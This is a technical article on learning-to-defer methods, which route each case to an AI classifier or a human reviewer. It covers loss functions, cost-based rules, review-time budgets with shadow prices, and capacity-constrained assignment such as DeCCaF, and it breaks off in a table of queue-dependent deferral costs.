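# Learning to defer under human constraints: routing decisions by time limits and by information the AI lacks

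## What learning to defer is, and what accuracy alone leaves out

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies how to divide decisions between an AI system and a person. For each case, the system either gives its own answer or hands the case to a human, whose answer is final. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, cite content moderation as an existing use, in which an algorithm on Facebook and other platforms filters posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and moderators screen the rest. Hospitals could divide chest X-rays in the same way, with a model reading some and a radiologist reading the others.

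The deferral policy is the rule that sends each case to the AI or to the human. A learned component called the rejector applies this rule, using only the information the AI has about the case. Coverage is the share of cases that the AI decides.

### The loss and the rule that minimises it

In the standard formulation a classifier $h$ maps the features $x$ of a case (the pixels of a film, the words of a post) to one of $K$ labels. The rejector $r$ maps the same features to 0, meaning that the classifier decides, or to 1, meaning that the human does. The human gives an answer $m$, perhaps after consulting things that are not in $x$. Writing $y$ for the correct label, Mozannar and Sontag define the loss of the whole system as

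$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=0\}+\mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=1\}\,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if it does not. Each case therefore adds 1 if whoever decided it was wrong, and the expected loss is simply the error rate of the combined system.

To find the best policy, take all the cases that share the same features $x$. If the classifier decides them, it can do no better than name the most probable label, and it errs with probability $1-\max_y P(Y=y\mid x)$. If the human decides them, the error probability is $1-P(M=Y\mid x)$. The smaller of the two should win, so the optimal rejector defers exactly when

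$$P(M=Y\mid X=x)\;\geq\;\max_y P(Y=y\mid X=x).$$

Suppose the best available model gives a film a 70% chance of being normal, and the radiologist reads films that look like this one correctly 80% of the time. Deferring cuts the error rate on such films from 30% to 20%. When the model and the radiologist are equally likely to be right, either choice gives the same loss. Mozannar and Sontag give these ties to the human, while Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, give them to the classifier.

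Both probabilities are conditional on $x$ alone, so the human's 80% is an average over every film that looks the same to the AI, including those where the radiologist knows the patient's history and those where she does not. In their 2020 formulation, Mozannar and Sontag already let the human use side information that the model lacks, and they name privacy as one reason for withholding it. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) note in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that such a human can outperform even the best possible classifier using only the model's features.

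### Abstention and deferral

The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer is much older than learning to defer. Chow (1957) treated the machine reading of printed characters as a problem of statistical inference, with weights on errors, rejections and correct recognitions. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. Under what is now known as Chow's rule, every rejection has the same cost $c$, and the classifier should answer only if its confidence exceeds $1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two labels and $c=0.2$. The classifier abstains when the probability of a positive label is between 0.2 and 0.8, answers "negative" below that range and "positive" above it, so probabilities of 0.88 and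 0.96 lead to the same decision.

Later work refined the scheme. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) describes two versions, one that fixes a target error rate and maximises coverage, and one that fixes coverage and minimises the error rate on the cases the classifier keeps. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish rejection for ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right relation between features and label, from rejection for novelty, where a case is too unlike the training data. They mention that a rejected case could go to a human expert, but the expert's ability plays no part in the decision to reject.

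*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) took the human's accuracy into account and gave learning to defer its name. Its example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at spotting the non-pigmented kind and has low confidence on those cases. If the model abstains when it is uncertain, every suspected case of that kind goes to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting it, the patient would do better with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues also proved that learning to reject is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's loss is the same on every example. For instance, if a radiologist is right 80% of the time on every sort of film, the rule above becomes Chow's rule with $c=0.2$. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes learning to reject more narrowly, as the case where the second decider is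 always right.

Deferring cases as if the reviewer were always right can make a system less accurate. In a simulation in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), automation without review was right in 92.7% of cases. Under a policy that ignored the reviewer's errors, accuracy fell to 91.3% when the reviewer was right 90% of the time and rose to 93.6% when the reviewer was right 95% of the time.

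### Training the classifier and the rejector together

Training needs past cases that each record the features, the correct label and the human's answer. The error count is hard to minimise directly because each case adds either 0 or 1, which gives a learning algorithm no slope to follow. Researchers instead minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. They call a surrogate consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, produces the optimal rule.

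Madras and colleagues used a loss that weights the model's loss and the human's loss by the probability of deferring. Mozannar and Sontag showed that a multi-class version of this loss is not consistent. When they tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the system learned never to defer, because the classifier's training loss went to zero while the human's did not change.

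Their own method adds one output to the classifier. Next to the $K$ labels stands an extra class, "defer", and the network turns its $K+1$ scores into probabilities $p$ that sum to 1. The surrogate loss for one case is

$$-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

When the human was wrong, the second term vanishes and the network learns the label in the ordinary way. When the human was right, training pushes up both the correct label and "defer". Over all cases with the same features, the minimum lies at

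$$p_y=\frac{P(Y=y\mid x)}{1+P(M=Y\mid x)},\qquad p_{\text{defer}}=\frac{P(M=Y\mid x)}{1+P(M=Y\mid x)}.$$

The denominators are equal, so picking the highest score gives the same decision as the optimal rule. For the film above, the scores are 0.39 for "normal", 0.17 for "abnormal" and 0.44 for "defer".

With unlimited data and capacity, one could get the same rule by training a classifier alone, training a second model to predict when the human is right, and comparing the two confidences. The argument for joint training is that real models have limits, and a classifier trained alone uses part of its capacity on cases the human would have handled anyway. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on 200 random problems with two groups of cases, a human competent on one group, and classifiers that could only draw a straight boundary. Joint training beat the separate method by 6.4 points of accuracy on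 average. The gain came only from a variant of the loss that drops the label term wherever the human is right; the plain loss matched the separate method. On CIFAR-10, with only 2,000 training images and a simulated human who knew five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate training reached 62.3%.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to anyone who has to pay the reviewers. They used real people's labels of the CIFAR-10 test images to simulate an average annotator, who was 95.2% accurate. The jointly trained system reached 96.3% accuracy and the separate method 95.1%. Coverage, the share of images the AI classified itself, was 52% in the joint system and 79% in the separate one. So the joint system was 1.2 points more accurate, but the human had to answer 48% of the images instead of 21%. The loss reflects the gain in accuracy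 but not the extra human work.

An error rate also doesn't show who bears the errors. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated human with equal accuracy on both groups. When the separate method combined the two, the gap was 0.449, although the system's accuracy was close to the best available.

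### Adding deferral to a finished model

The obvious way to account for the human's work is to add a fixed penalty $c_0$ to every deferral. Mozannar and Sontag remark that their analysis can easily include such a penalty, but training with it is harder. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) found in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that the joint losses underfit when $c_0$ is above zero, so the classifier fails to learn even its training set properly. The penalty enters the loss as a small reward for every label, right or wrong. On a case that the human gets wrong, the ideal score for a label becomes $(P(Y=y\mid x)+c_0)/(1+Kc_0)$, where $K$ is the number of labels. With 100 labels and a penalty of 0.1, two labels with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 get ideal scores of about 0.09 and 0.02, and a network trained on a finite sample can easily rank them in the wrong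 order.

They instead train without the charge and add it afterwards, in one of two ways. Threshold correction estimates each label's probability and the human's chance of error, $e(x)$, and defers when the classifier's chance of error is at least $e(x)+c_0$. Changing $c_0$ then requires no retraining. Rejector training freezes the classifier and fits only the "defer" score, with a loss that compares the classifier's error with the human's error plus the charge. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, both methods beat the joint losses at most deferral rates, most clearly when the system deferred few cases. The "human" in these tests was a second neural network trained on only some of the classes.

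Post-hoc methods are the natural choice for someone who has bought a model and cannot retrain it, but their performance depends on the classifier they start from. On a synthetic problem where a linear model could not estimate the label probabilities well, threshold correction did worse than rejector training. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) calls joint training "single-stage" and methods that keep the predictor fixed "two-stage".

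Joint training with a shared set of scores is still the standard method, but it has another problem when there are several humans to choose from. Montreuil and colleagues calculate that if six of eight experts are right on a case, the simplest joint loss gives that case seven times its ordinary weight in training. Cases on which most experts agree tend to be easy, so the extra weight tends to go to easy cases. They propose one set of outputs for the labels and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert. Narasimhan and colleagues had already split the outputs in much the same way for a single expert, which suggests that the shared "defer" class may not be the best starting point for a new system.

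### What the rule omits

Under all of these training methods, the basic rule still compares only the AI's chance of being right with the human's. Two films, A and B, might reach a radiologist ten minutes before her shift ends, each needing ten minutes to read. On films like A, the AI is right 90% of the time and the radiologist 92%. On films like B, the AI is right 60% of the time and the radiologist 85%. The rule defers both films to the radiologist, although she has time to read only one.

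She can read only one, and the AI will decide the other. If she takes A, the expected number of errors is 0.08 + 0.40 = 0.48. If she takes B, it is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. The rule gives no reason to choose B because it is based on the assumption that a human is always available.

It also assumes that her time has no value. If ten minutes of her time are worth as much as avoiding 0.05 of an error, film A should stay with the AI even on a quiet morning, because deferring it avoids only 0.02 of an error. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes penalties for the review and for the time a case spends waiting.

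The 92% is an average over the working day, and a drop of three points reverses the decision on A. Drops of that size are common. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Availability also changes, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) varies both accuracy and availability in its experiments. Most of the field has kept the human constant. *One-Stage Top-$k$ Learning-to-Defer* (2025) lists fixed expert behaviour and precomputed expert answers among the field's usual constraints.

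The radiologist may have the patient's earlier films, which the AI lacks. According to *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), standard methods treat the information each expert has as fixed, so they don't consider whether she should open those films. A deferral policy also can't combine what the human and the AI know. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a case in which no policy for choosing between human and model is right more than half the time, while a model given the human's information as well as its own is always right.

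Finally, the 92% usually comes from the hospital's records. Suppose the hospital learns the true diagnosis only for patients whom the radiologist sent for further tests. The records then omit the cases of disease she missed. If her real accuracy on films like A is 88%, the AI should have kept them, but a check against the same records would still show 92%.

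## Putting a price on a deferral

To decide whether film A is worth ten minutes of a radiologist's time, a hospital has to express the time and the errors in the same unit. That unit can be money, minutes of review, or errors avoided.

### The cost-based rule

Take a case with features $x$. Let $e_A(x)$ be the AI's probability of error, $e_H(x)$ the human's, and $c$ the cost of an error. If the AI decides, the expected cost is $c\,e_A(x)$. If the human decides, it is $c\,e_H(x)+d(x)$. Here $d(x)$ is the cost of deferral: the review time, the waiting, and the exposure of any sensitive data the human opens. The policy should therefore defer when

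$$c\,[\,e_A(x)-e_H(x)\,]\;>\;d(x).$$

Setting $c=1$ and $d=0$ gives the accuracy rule again, apart from ties, and a constant $d$ gives the fixed penalty that Narasimhan and colleagues add to a finished model. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that choosing case by case is best overall, because the total cost is a sum over cases and is smallest when every term is. The proof holds only if deferring one case doesn't change the cost of the others, so it fails when the human runs out of time.

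Raising the price reduces the number of deferrals. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) describes a forecasting task in which the system could pay a fee to consult an outside expert. At a fee of 0.8, the system consulted an expert in 60.6% of rounds, and its forecasting errors and fees totaled 3.078, against 4.183 for never consulting anyone. At a fee of 6.4, it did no better than never consulting, and always consulting would have brought the total to 8.898.

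The human's error probability may also depend on what she looks up. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* assigns one fee to the expert and another to each source of information. A source is worth consulting for a given expert exactly when it reduces the expected error cost by more than its fee. The policy finds the best option for each expert, either a source or none, and then compares the experts. An exposure cost can be included as the fee for opening a file.

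### When one kind of error costs more

So far $c$ has been the same for every error, but in most applications a miss and a false alarm do different amounts of harm. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* studies a model that predicts, from weather and river-flow data, whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. Its main scenario uses illustrative penalties of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. If the model predicts a safe day, its only possible error is a miss, so a perfect reviewer should check the prediction whenever the chance of error exceeds 1/100. If it predicts a warm day, the threshold is 1/3.

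The same costs apply to the reviewer's own mistakes. Suppose she is right on 99% of warm days and 99% of safe days. The threshold for reviewing predicted-safe days barely moves, from 1% to 1.04%, but no predicted-warm day is now worth reviewing. Even if an alarm has a 50% chance of being false, letting it stand costs 1.5 on average, while reviewing it costs 1.515. The review itself costs 1, and there is a 1% chance of a mistake, which costs 51.5 on average because she will sometimes cancel a correct alarm and cause a miss.

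Some of the savings from accounting for unequal costs don't require a reviewer, because the AI can raise an alarm at a lower probability. On the river data, a fully automatic policy with this lower threshold cost 0.596 a day. Two deferral heuristics that sent 55% and 75% of days to review cost 0.814 and 1.244, while Chow's rule sent 31% and cost 0.416. A fair test of a deferral policy therefore compares it with an AI whose threshold reflects the costs.

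Penalties can also differ from case to case. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores language models on 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty $L$ for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 and refusing an answerable question loses 2, so a model should answer an answerable question only if its chance of being right is at least $(L-2)/(1+L)$. This threshold is 73% when $L=10$ and 97% when $L=100$. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%, yet Gemini had the higher utility score, 0.82 against 0.73. Gemini avoided more of the heavily penalized errors and more often declined questions that had no proper answer.

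### A benefits office with 1,200 minutes

In this example, which uses invented figures, a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day. Its staff have 1,200 minutes for review, and a wrong decision costs 100.

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a day | 700 | 200 | 100 |
| AI error rate | 2% | 20% | 30% |
| Human error rate | 4% | 10% | 5% with the medical file, 28% without |
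| Minutes per review | any | 5 | 12 |
| Exposure cost | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Saving per claim, before time | −2 | 10 | 21 |
| Saving per minute | none | 2.00 | 1.75 |

Type C claims depend on a medical file that is closed to the AI. An exposure cost of 4 means that the office considers opening 25 files as bad as making one wrong decision. Opening the file cuts the human's expected error cost from 28 to 5, a gain of 23 for a fee of 4, so a reviewer who takes a type C claim should open it. The office decides every claim on the day it arrives, so there is no cost of waiting. (Where cases do queue, as in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the cost of a deferral depends on how busy the reviewers are.)

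Type A claims should stay with the AI even if review took no time, because humans make more errors on them than it does. The other two types are both worth deferring, but one needs 1,000 minutes of review and the other 1,200, and the office has only 1,200 in all. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of cases that need review times the minutes each one takes must not exceed the reviewers' time. Otherwise, some cases go unreviewed or all of them get a more superficial review.

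If the office ranks claims by how much more accurate the human is, type C comes first, with a gain of 25 points against 10. The 100 type C claims take all 1,200 minutes and save $100\times 21=2{,}100$. If the office ranks claims by saving per minute, it reviews all 200 type B claims in 1,000 minutes and then 16 type C claims in 192 minutes, which saves $2{,}000+336=2{,}336$.

The first plan prevents one more error a day than the second, 25 against 24, but it opens 84 more medical files, 100 against 16. At 4 a file, the extra files cost 336, and the extra error prevented is worth 100. Without the exposure cost, type C would save 2.08 a minute and rank first. The order changes once the exposure cost exceeds 1 a file.

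In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on AI-written answers. They scored each answer by multiplying its probability of being wrong, how easily a reviewer could correct it, and its impact, then dividing by the cost of review. Their benchmark had 720 answers, half of them wrong, and a budget of 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full score caught almost the same number of wrong answers, but about 43 of those caught by risk alone were correctable, compared with 102 for the full score. The full score left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because those were often hard to correct. The errors were artificial, every review cost the same, and the researchers assigned the correctability scores themselves.

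Ranking by saving per minute isn't always optimal. Choosing whole cases of different lengths is a knapsack problem, like filling a bag of fixed size with the most valuable items, so Park and colleagues call the ranking a greedy heuristic. In the benefits office, the greedy plan leaves 8 minutes unused. Dropping one type B claim makes room for a seventeenth of type C, and the new plan uses 1,199 minutes and saves 2,347. In *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, Charusaie and Samadi (2024) prove that finding the exact best yes-or-no policy under a review budget is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. The simple ranking is good enough for an office like this one, where it saves only 11 less than the better plan.

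### The shadow price of a minute

The time limit can be turned back into a price. Let $s_i$ be the saving from deferring case $i$, after exposure and waiting but before time, let $t_i$ be its minutes, and let $T$ be the minutes available. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the case goes to a human and 0 if not, with fractions allowed. The office wants to maximise $\sum_i a_i s_i$ while keeping $\sum_i a_i t_i\leq T$. Now choose any price $\lambda\geq 0$ and pay the office $\lambda$ for every unused minute:

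$$\sum_i a_i s_i+\lambda\Big(T-\sum_i a_i t_i\Big)=\lambda T+\sum_i a_i\,(s_i-\lambda t_i).$$

For a plan that respects the limit, the payment is never negative, so the expression is at least as large as the plan's saving. The right-hand side is largest when the office defers exactly the cases with $s_i>\lambda t_i$. Every $\lambda$ therefore gives a ceiling on what any plan can save, and the best $\lambda$ gives the lowest ceiling. For the benefits office, the ceiling is 2,600 at a price of 1.50, 2,350 at 1.75 and 2,400 at 2.00. The lowest is at 1.75, which is the saving per minute of the claims the office can only partly cover.

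This multiplier is the shadow price, the amount that one more minute of review would save. Claims can't be split, so the saving rises in steps, but an extra hour is enough to review five more type C claims, which saves 105, or 1.75 a minute. The shadow price depends on how much review time is available.

| Review minutes a day | An extra minute goes to | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Type B | 2.00 |
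| 1,000 to 2,200 | Type C | 1.75 |
| Over 2,200 | Nothing | 0 |

Lei and colleagues derive their penalty for needless refusals in the same way, from a shared budget for the follow-up requests that refusals cause. They prove that the penalty is above zero only if the budget is used up. The falling values are also general, since *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* shows that when cases take equal time, each additional review saves no more than the one before.

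A price alone doesn't always determine the plan. At 1.75 a minute, deferring a type C claim saves 21 and takes 21 worth of time, so the rule doesn't settle whether to defer it. At 1.74, the rule defers every type C claim and the plan takes 2,200 minutes. At 1.76, it defers none and the plan takes 1,000. No price produces a plan of 1,200 minutes. Charusaie and Samadi give an extreme case in which the human is always right and the AI has a 50% chance of being right on each case. At the shadow price every case is tied, so a rule that defers only for a strict gain defers nothing and is wrong half the time. With a budget of 20%, deferring that share of cases at random lowers the error rate to 40%. The office also needs a rule for ties, and choosing the 16 type C claims by lot is a fair one.

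The calculation leaves out staff wages because the office pays for 1,200 minutes whatever the staff review, so wages are the same under every plan. Charging them to each claim would count the time twice, once through the limit and once through the wage. If the wage were 1.90 a minute and were charged this way, a type C review would appear to cost 22.80 and save 21, so the office would stop deferring type C. Then 200 minutes it had already paid for would go unused, at a loss of 336 a day. Wages matter when the office can change the number of staff hours. Another hour is worth buying if it costs less than 1.75 a minute. If the reviewers have other useful work, such as answering claimants' calls, the value of the work they give up is a cost of review.

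### Prices and hard limits

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine learning relies too much on fixed penalties. They accept penalties for soft preferences but want non-negotiable requirements stated as limits. One reason is mathematical. In a small example, every penalty below 1 breaks the limit and every penalty above 1 goes far beyond what the limit requires, much like the jump at 1.75. Another reason is that the right penalty takes work to find. For a neural network that had to drop half of its parameters, finding it took seven full training runs. This second reason matters less for an office that adds the price to a finished model.

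Their argument about accountability applies fully here. An auditor can check whether reviewers exceeded a stated limit of 20 medical files a day. If the office sets only an exposure cost of 4, the auditor has no stated limit to check against, and lowering the cost to 2 can pass for a technical adjustment.

Waiting, exposure and overtime can often be given prices, because a little more of any of them may be acceptable in return for fewer errors. A law that requires a person to decide every refusal has to be treated as a limit, because no saving would justify breaking it. The staff's available minutes on a given day are also a limit. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that a constant deferral cost can't represent staff who work different shifts or take days off, and that the system has to account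 for capacity while it is in use. If illness cuts the office's staff time to 900 minutes, a policy that still charges 1.75 a minute sends it 1,000 minutes of type B claims.

People can also set a workload limit and have an algorithm find the deferral price that meets it. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) sets a lower and an upper bound on the human's workload and adjusts a multiplier for each bound.

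Limits can also correct differences in error rates between claimant types, which the total cost does not show. Under the greedy plan, 26% of type C claimants get a wrong decision, against 10% for type B and 2% for type A. Under the plan that spent all its time on type C, their rate was 5%. Charusaie and Samadi handle fairness limits and review budgets in one framework. Here, requiring an error rate of at most 20% for every type would reduce the saving only slightly, from 2,336 to 2,280. The office would review 40 type C claims and 144 type B claims.

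### Finding the prices

One way to estimate the harm an error would do is to ask people to compare errors. People find it hard to put a number on a single harm, so Lei and colleagues use best-worst scaling, in which a judge sees four questions at a time and picks the one where a failure would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model turns many such choices into a score for each question. Their judges were language models, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human judgments on a sample. The scores measure only relative harm, so someone still has to decide how many minutes of review one step on the scale is worth.

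An existing target can also determine how much each kind of error counts. Alves and colleagues studied bank account applications, where the accepted goal was to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of honest applicants. They calculated from this goal that a wrong rejection counts 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud, so one missed fraud equals about 17.5 wrong rejections. They then repeated their tests with the ratio five times higher and five times lower.

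Existing checks give another estimate of how bad an error is. If the benefits office already does a second check that takes 30 minutes and catches an error in one claim out of 20, it uses 600 minutes per error caught, and presumably considers an error at least as bad as losing that much time. The inference is weak if the office keeps the check out of habit or introduced it after one embarrassing case. Some estimates are in money, such as one study of radiologists that converted diagnostic quality into dollars.

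Rough prices often suffice. With an error at 100, the greedy plan is the same for every exposure cost between 1 and 23, so the office doesn't need to settle whether opening a file costs 3 or 10. With the exposure cost at 4, the plan is the same for every error cost between about 18 and 400. The error rates in the table need the same check, since the office has to estimate them from its records.

The people who set the prices often don't bear the consequences. Claimants are harmed by wrongful refusals, by waiting and by having strangers read their medical files. Taxpayers fund wrongful payments, and the office spends staff time on reviews. An office that sets every price alone has a reason to put a high price on its own time and a low one on claimants' privacy. Claimants should take part in the comparisons, and the office should publish the prices it uses.

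Some people will object to any exposure cost, whatever its size. They think a claimant keeps her right to private psychiatric notes even if reading them would prevent a quarter of an error, and that a figure of 4 misdescribes what is at stake. The cost-based rule still works if the office drops the exposure cost and instead forbids reviewers to open any medical file. If a type C review without the file also takes 12 minutes, the office then prevents about 20.3 errors a day instead of 24.

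A limit still has a shadow price. If the office allows ten files a day and an eleventh would save 23, an economist might conclude that the office values a claimant's privacy at 23 or more. Someone who regards privacy as a right can reject that conclusion and still use the number as a measure of the harm the limit does to other claimants through wrong decisions.

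## Routing when reviewers are few and cases must wait

The benefits office could find its shadow price because it saw the whole day's claims before assigning any, and because all its staff were equally good at reviewing them. In most teams, reviewers differ in skill and working hours. In many settings, cases also arrive one at a time, and each deferral lengthens the wait for the next case.

### A fixed number of reviews per period

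Alves and colleagues designed DeCCaF, short for "deferral under cost and capacity constraints", for teams in which each analyst can review a set number of cases per period. Its classifier estimates the probability that a case is, for example, fraudulent. A second model estimates the probability that each analyst would decide each case correctly. An assigner then uses both estimates to divide the cases among the analysts and the classifier.

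The second model needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is often all an office has. Earlier methods for teams needed every expert's answer on every training case. Alves and colleagues train a single model for the whole team and give it the analyst's identity as an input, so one analyst's records help predict how well the others will perform.

DeCCaF handles cases in batches. Each batch contains the cases that draw on the same period's analyst capacity, such as one day's alerts. The capacity matrix $H$ has a row for each batch and a column for each analyst. The entry $H_{bj}$ is the number of cases that analyst $j$ can take from batch $b$, which is zero if the analyst is on holiday. Training doesn't use the matrix, so a change in the rota doesn't require a new model.

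For each case $i$ the options are the classifier's two possible answers and each of the analysts. Let $\hat p_{ia}$ be the estimated probability that option $a$ leads to a correct decision, and let $A_{ia}$ be 1 if the assigner chooses that option and 0 if not. The assigner then solves

$$\max_A\sum_i\sum_a \hat p_{ia}A_{ia}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i A_{ij}=H_{bj}\ \text{for each analyst } j,\qquad \sum_a A_{ia}=1\ \text{for each case } i.$$

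The first condition requires each analyst to receive exactly their set number of cases, though an office can treat that number as a maximum instead. The second assigns each case to one decider. Since $H$ counts cases, an office whose reviews differ in length would replace the count with the total minutes of review.

Assigning a whole batch of cases together can give better results than assigning them one at a time. Suppose two analysts can each review one claim, and the AI has a 70% chance of being right on each of today's two claims.

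| | Ana | Ben | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 95% | 90% | 70% |
| Claim 2 | 90% | 60% | 70% |

A system that takes the claims in order gives claim 1 to Ana. She can then take no more claims, so claim 2 goes to the AI, and the expected number of errors is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. Giving claim 1 to Ben and claim 2 to Ana lowers it to 0.20. With hundreds of cases there are too many possible assignments to list, so Alves and colleagues use CP-SAT, a constraint solver from Google. On their machine, running it for more than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement.

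To account for unequal error costs, they give cases with costlier errors more weight in training. The assigner then adds up the resulting probabilities as though a ten-point gain were worth the same on every alert. In their main scenario, a missed fraud costs 1 and a wrong rejection 0.057, so the average cost at stake is about 0.53 on an alert with a 50% chance of fraud and 0.08 on one with a 2% chance. The same gain in weighted probability is therefore worth about seven times as much on the riskier alert. It would be safer for the assigner to minimise expected cost directly.

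### DeCCaF on fraud alerts

Large public datasets with many experts' decisions are scarce, so Alves and colleagues simulated nine fraud analysts. They started from a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and only these went to the analysts and the classifier. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the application's features and the alert model's score. For training, the system had about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, on alerts assigned at random.

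The researchers combined two alert rates with three cost ratios and ran 25 variations of each combination. The classifier and the nine analysts each took about a tenth of the alerts. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts for the main cost ratio.

| | Alert model flags 5% of honest applicants | Alert model flags 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every alert | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier decides every alert | 4.58 | 4.01 |
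| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Highest-scoring decider with a free place | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4% with DeCCaF. It did significantly better than the "highest-scoring decider" method in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, with the lower alert rate and the lowest penalty for false alarms, it beat random assignment in only 56% of the variations. In that combination, the models ranked the analysts' likelihood of being correct worse than chance would. Their rankings were also worse than chance at the higher alert rate, but DeCCaF beat random assignment in 88% of those variations, perhaps because it could still choose which alerts to leave to the classifier.

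The experiment doesn't show whether DeCCaF's saving comes from its shared model, its assignment step or both, because the rival method trains a separate model for each analyst and also assigns alerts one at a time. The classifier also had a fixed share of the work, whereas a real office would let it decide everything the analysts have no time for.

Alves and colleagues also argue against training the classifier and the rejector together when staffing varies. Joint training makes the classifier weakest on the cases it normally defers, which it must decide itself when analysts are away. They also warn that a very good analyst may receive all the hardest cases, which would raise her error rate and hurt her performance reviews. They propose occasionally sending every analyst some randomly chosen cases and comparing the analysts on those.

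### When the queue keeps growing

DeCCaF needs the whole batch before it can assign any cases. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes an online method that learns each agent's abilities during use and keeps each agent's workload near a long-run target. Even if workloads stay near that target over the long run, many cases can still arrive at once, and some may wait for hours.

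The least that a deferral policy must do is keep the backlog from growing without end. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the condition for a standard queue with $k$ reviewers. If $a$ cases arrive per hour, the AI defers a share $q$ of them and each reviewer finishes $\mu$ per hour, then

$$\frac{a\,q}{k\,\mu}<1.$$

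With 60 films an hour and two radiologists who each read ten, the AI must defer fewer than a third of the films.

Cases can still wait a long time when deferrals stay just below the limit. For a single reviewer who finishes ten cases an hour, with random arrivals and random review times, the average time from deferral to decision is $1/(10-n)$ hours when $n$ cases an hour reach her. That is 12 minutes at five cases an hour, 30 minutes at eight, an hour at nine and two hours at nine and a half. The same paper proposes allowing the AI a higher error rate when reviewers are short of time, so that it defers fewer cases.

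### The cost of adding a case to the queue

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* derives a deferral rule that depends on how many cases are waiting. At most one case arrives per round. A language model answers it and attaches a confidence level, and answers at that level are right with probability $p$. The system either releases the answer or puts the case in a queue for a pool of experts. It incurs a penalty of $c$ for a wrong answer, $c_r$ for a review, and $c_w$ per round for each waiting case. The system can't defer when the queue is full.

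Suppose $b$ cases are waiting. Let $C$ be the number that the experts finish before the next round, and let $V_{t+1}(n)$ be the expected cost from the next round on if $n$ cases are then in the queue. Releasing the answer costs

$$c(1-p)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(\max(b-C,0))\big],$$

and deferring the case costs

$$c_r+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(\max(b+1-C,0))\big].$$

The charge for the $b$ cases already waiting is the same either way and drops out. The system should therefore defer when

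$$c(1-p)>M_t(b),\quad M_t(b)=c_r+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(\max(b+1-C,0))-V_{t+1}(\max(b-C,0))\big].$$

The left side is the expected cost of an error. $M_t(b)$ is the marginal cost of deferral, which consists of the review and all the extra waiting that one more case causes, now and later. It replaces the fixed cost of deferral in the earlier rule and rises with the backlog.

In the last round no later case can be held up, so the only extra waiting is the new case's own. If the experts finish one case per round with probability $\mu$, a case with $b$ others ahead of it leaves after $(b+1)/\mu$ rounds on average. The experts have one chance to finish a case before the first waiting charge, so the new case pays for one round fewer:

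$$M_T(b)=c_r+c_w\Big(\frac{b+1}{\mu}-1\Big).$$

The paper's experiments use an error cost of 1, a review cost of 0.25, a waiting cost of 0.03, a service rate $\mu$ of 0.35 and a queue of at most eight cases.

| Cases waiting | Marginal cost of deferral | Defer if the AI's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.306 | 69.4% |
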